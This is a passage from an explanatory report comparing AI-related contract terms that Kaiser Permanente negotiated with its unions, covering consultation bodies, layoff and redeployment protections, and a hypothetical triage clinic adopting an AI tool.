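Kaiser's demand on layoffs was more concrete. According to Becker's summary of the supervisors' report, the existing contract prohibits layoffs that result from subcontracting, and Kaiser wanted to replace this with language that expressly allows them and sets out severance. The northern therapists would lose an existing protection, which concerns outside providers, not AI.

The union's statement of September 1 is the latest dated account of the talks. No report of a contract, further mediation or another strike had appeared by early December 2026, so the outcome of the dispute was still unknown.

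### The Alliance agreement on AI

Kaiser told the therapists that its proposed committee resembled a framework it had agreed on with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff. The Alliance's unions belong to a labor-management partnership that dates from 1997 and that NUHW has stayed out of.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached the agreement. Seventeen union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in all. In its message to the therapists, Kaiser quoted the report's description of the result as a "landmark agreement."

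The researchers, based mainly at MIT, had some ties to the parties. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers in AI decisions, and Kaiser and the Alliance had the right to comment on a draft of the report. But the researchers criticize the agreement, writing that its opening statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails."

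The agreement relies on two bodies. One is a new national task force of five union and five management members, which Kaiser and the Alliance are to set up within 120 days of ratification. It will hear about planned technology, advise on training and recommend how Kaiser should develop and introduce new tools. It will normally consider only projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, though it may agree to take up other large ones.

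The other body already exists as more than 3,500 "unit-based teams," in which workers and managers from the same department solve everyday problems together. Under the agreement, the teams will get training in innovation and a better system for recording ideas, so that a suggestion from one clinic can reach others. A triage team could use these to propose software that removes duplicate data entry, for example, but they would be less useful to a team trying to stop software chosen at headquarters. The negotiators did not settle how the teams and the task force would work together.

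The hardest argument was over when Kaiser should consult workers. Union negotiators wanted a role from the "inception" of a project, when managers decide what problem to solve and whether technology is the answer. Managers sometimes said the earliest realistic stage was the start of implementation planning. They cited confidentiality, the technical knowledge needed to judge products, and the number of places in Kaiser where such decisions begin. One manager warned that "inception" was so hard to define that putting it in the contract would lead to grievances.

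The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), does not use the word. It includes a promise to incorporate employees' input into the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The unions could therefore ask to be involved early but would struggle to prove that Kaiser had consulted them too late. Kochan and colleagues note that few of the managers in the talks made technology decisions themselves. Union members repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

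A related dispute was over workers' power to override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed professionals to make clinical decisions and holds them accountable. This safeguard works only if a licensed professional is involved, and NUHW complains that triage often involves none. The Alliance settled for wording that technology should complement clinical judgment, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate."

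Kaiser must also tell the unions about any new AI for monitoring productivity or performance. This is a specific duty, unlike most of the text, and the unions can pursue disputes about it under their local contracts.

### The older agreement on layoffs

The AI agreement contains no new protection against layoffs. Kochan and colleagues explain that the negotiators barely discussed the subject because an older agreement already covered it. The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits Kaiser "to re-deploy, not lay-off, employees who are displaced." The Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* reported at the time that the agreement had no expiration date.

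Under the 1999 agreement, a displaced worker should get a job with comparable hours, pay, shift and location, and in a comparable classification if possible. A worker who has to take a lower-paid job keeps the old rate for at least a year. After that, the new job's pay scale applies unless the two sides have agreed otherwise.

The agreement makes an exception for "extraordinary circumstances," and Kaiser's leaders decide what qualifies. Its examples are events that affect a significant number of employees, such as closures, severe financial losses and "technological changes which impact job classifications." The usual minimum terms then do not apply, and Kaiser and the unions hold a high-level review to work out what is appropriate. The protection is therefore least certain if AI replaces a whole type of job.

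The AI agreement also refers to clause 1.K.5, on union security. In the *2015 National Agreement* (2015), published by OFNHP, an Oregon union in the Alliance, the clause with that number covers union representation in new positions. If the numbering is unchanged, the clause addresses another worry the union side raised, that Kaiser could redesign a job so much that it was no longer a union job.

Relations between Kaiser and the Alliance broke down soon after the AI talks. The Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them, UNAC/UHCP, struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser ended national bargaining and began negotiating with each local union separately. The local unions settled in March for raises totaling 21.5 percent over four years, and each contract included the AI agreement as an addendum.

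The layoff protection fared better than the partnership. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a memorandum drafted for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, keeps the 1999 agreement "in full force and effect." It moves the unit-based teams into a separate document whose initial term ends on December 31, 2026. Talks on how to "reconstitute" the partnership are due to end the same day unless both sides extend them. The teams would not automatically end then, but half of the arrangements for consulting workers about AI depend on a partnership that Kaiser and the unions are still renegotiating.

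### Food and commercial workers and nurses

United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) Local 400 told its members that their 2026 agreement included "AI language to help shape and safeguard the future of healthcare workers," but did not quote that language. It is probably the Alliance text, which went into every Alliance local's contract. If so, it mostly provides for consultation, and the members' job security would come from the 1999 agreement.

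The California Nurses Association was still fighting over the issue. Its Kaiser members had struck in sympathy with the therapists in March. In July, Johnson (2026), in *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs*, reported that nurses who answer advice and triage calls thought surveillance was threatening their duty of care to patients. Vinasco (2026), in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, then reported that nurses planned to picket across California over short staffing and protections around AI in patient care on September 1, the day of the San Francisco vote. Like the therapists, the nurses had added AI to an existing complaint about staffing.

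### Three protections and one triage team

The table compares what Kaiser agreed with two groups of workers and what it has publicly offered the northern therapists.

| Term | Southern therapists | Alliance unions | Kaiser's offers to northern therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose of technology | To assist and not to replace | To complement clinical judgment | To support clinicians, in a letter offered in 2025 |
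| Consultation | Notice, and a committee of eight | A task force of ten and unit-based teams | An AI committee |
| Layoffs caused by technology | Notice and seniority rights | Redeployment, with an exception | No specific offer published |
| Raises, added up | 20% | 21.5% | 17.5% |

Suppose a Kaiser clinic has 12 licensed triage therapists, and Kaiser introduces a tool that halves their work. The clinic then has enough triage work for six of them.

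If their only protection is a statement of intent like the southern clause, Kaiser can lay off six people and say it bought the tool to help therapists. The union would probably lose unless it had strong evidence of another purpose, such as a budget listing six salaries as expected savings.

A right to be consulted could do more for patients. Therapists on a committee might notice that the tool, like Kaiser's phone script, asks about suicidal thoughts only in the past five days, and recommend a longer period. They might also persuade Kaiser to have a clinician review the answers. But Kaiser is less likely to change a product it has already bought and installed. If the committee recommended keeping all 12 therapists, Kaiser could refuse. Under the Alliance's version, the national task force would not normally consider the tool if Kaiser used it in only one market.

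A limit on layoffs like the one in the 1999 agreement would require Kaiser to find the six therapists comparable work. The triage team would still shrink, and Kaiser would still use the tool with patients, however well or badly it worked. Kaiser could hardly call six reassignments an extraordinary circumstance, but it might be able to claim one if it introduced the same tool throughout Northern California and abolished the job of triage therapist.

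For the six therapists, the limit on layoffs is the most valuable of the three. It might also shorten waits, because if all six moved into treatment and each had 30 appointments a week, the clinic could offer 180 more appointments weekly. A promise to redeploy triage therapists would cost Kaiser little as long as demand for therapy keeps growing.

Kaiser may not want to guarantee jobs in treatment for people who leave triage, because it also wants to send more patients to outside providers and to be able to lay off therapists as a result. The 1999 agreement also calls for unions to be flexible about seniority, job posting and other contract rights when Kaiser needs to place displaced workers, and it is part of a cooperative relationship with management that NUHW has long criticized.
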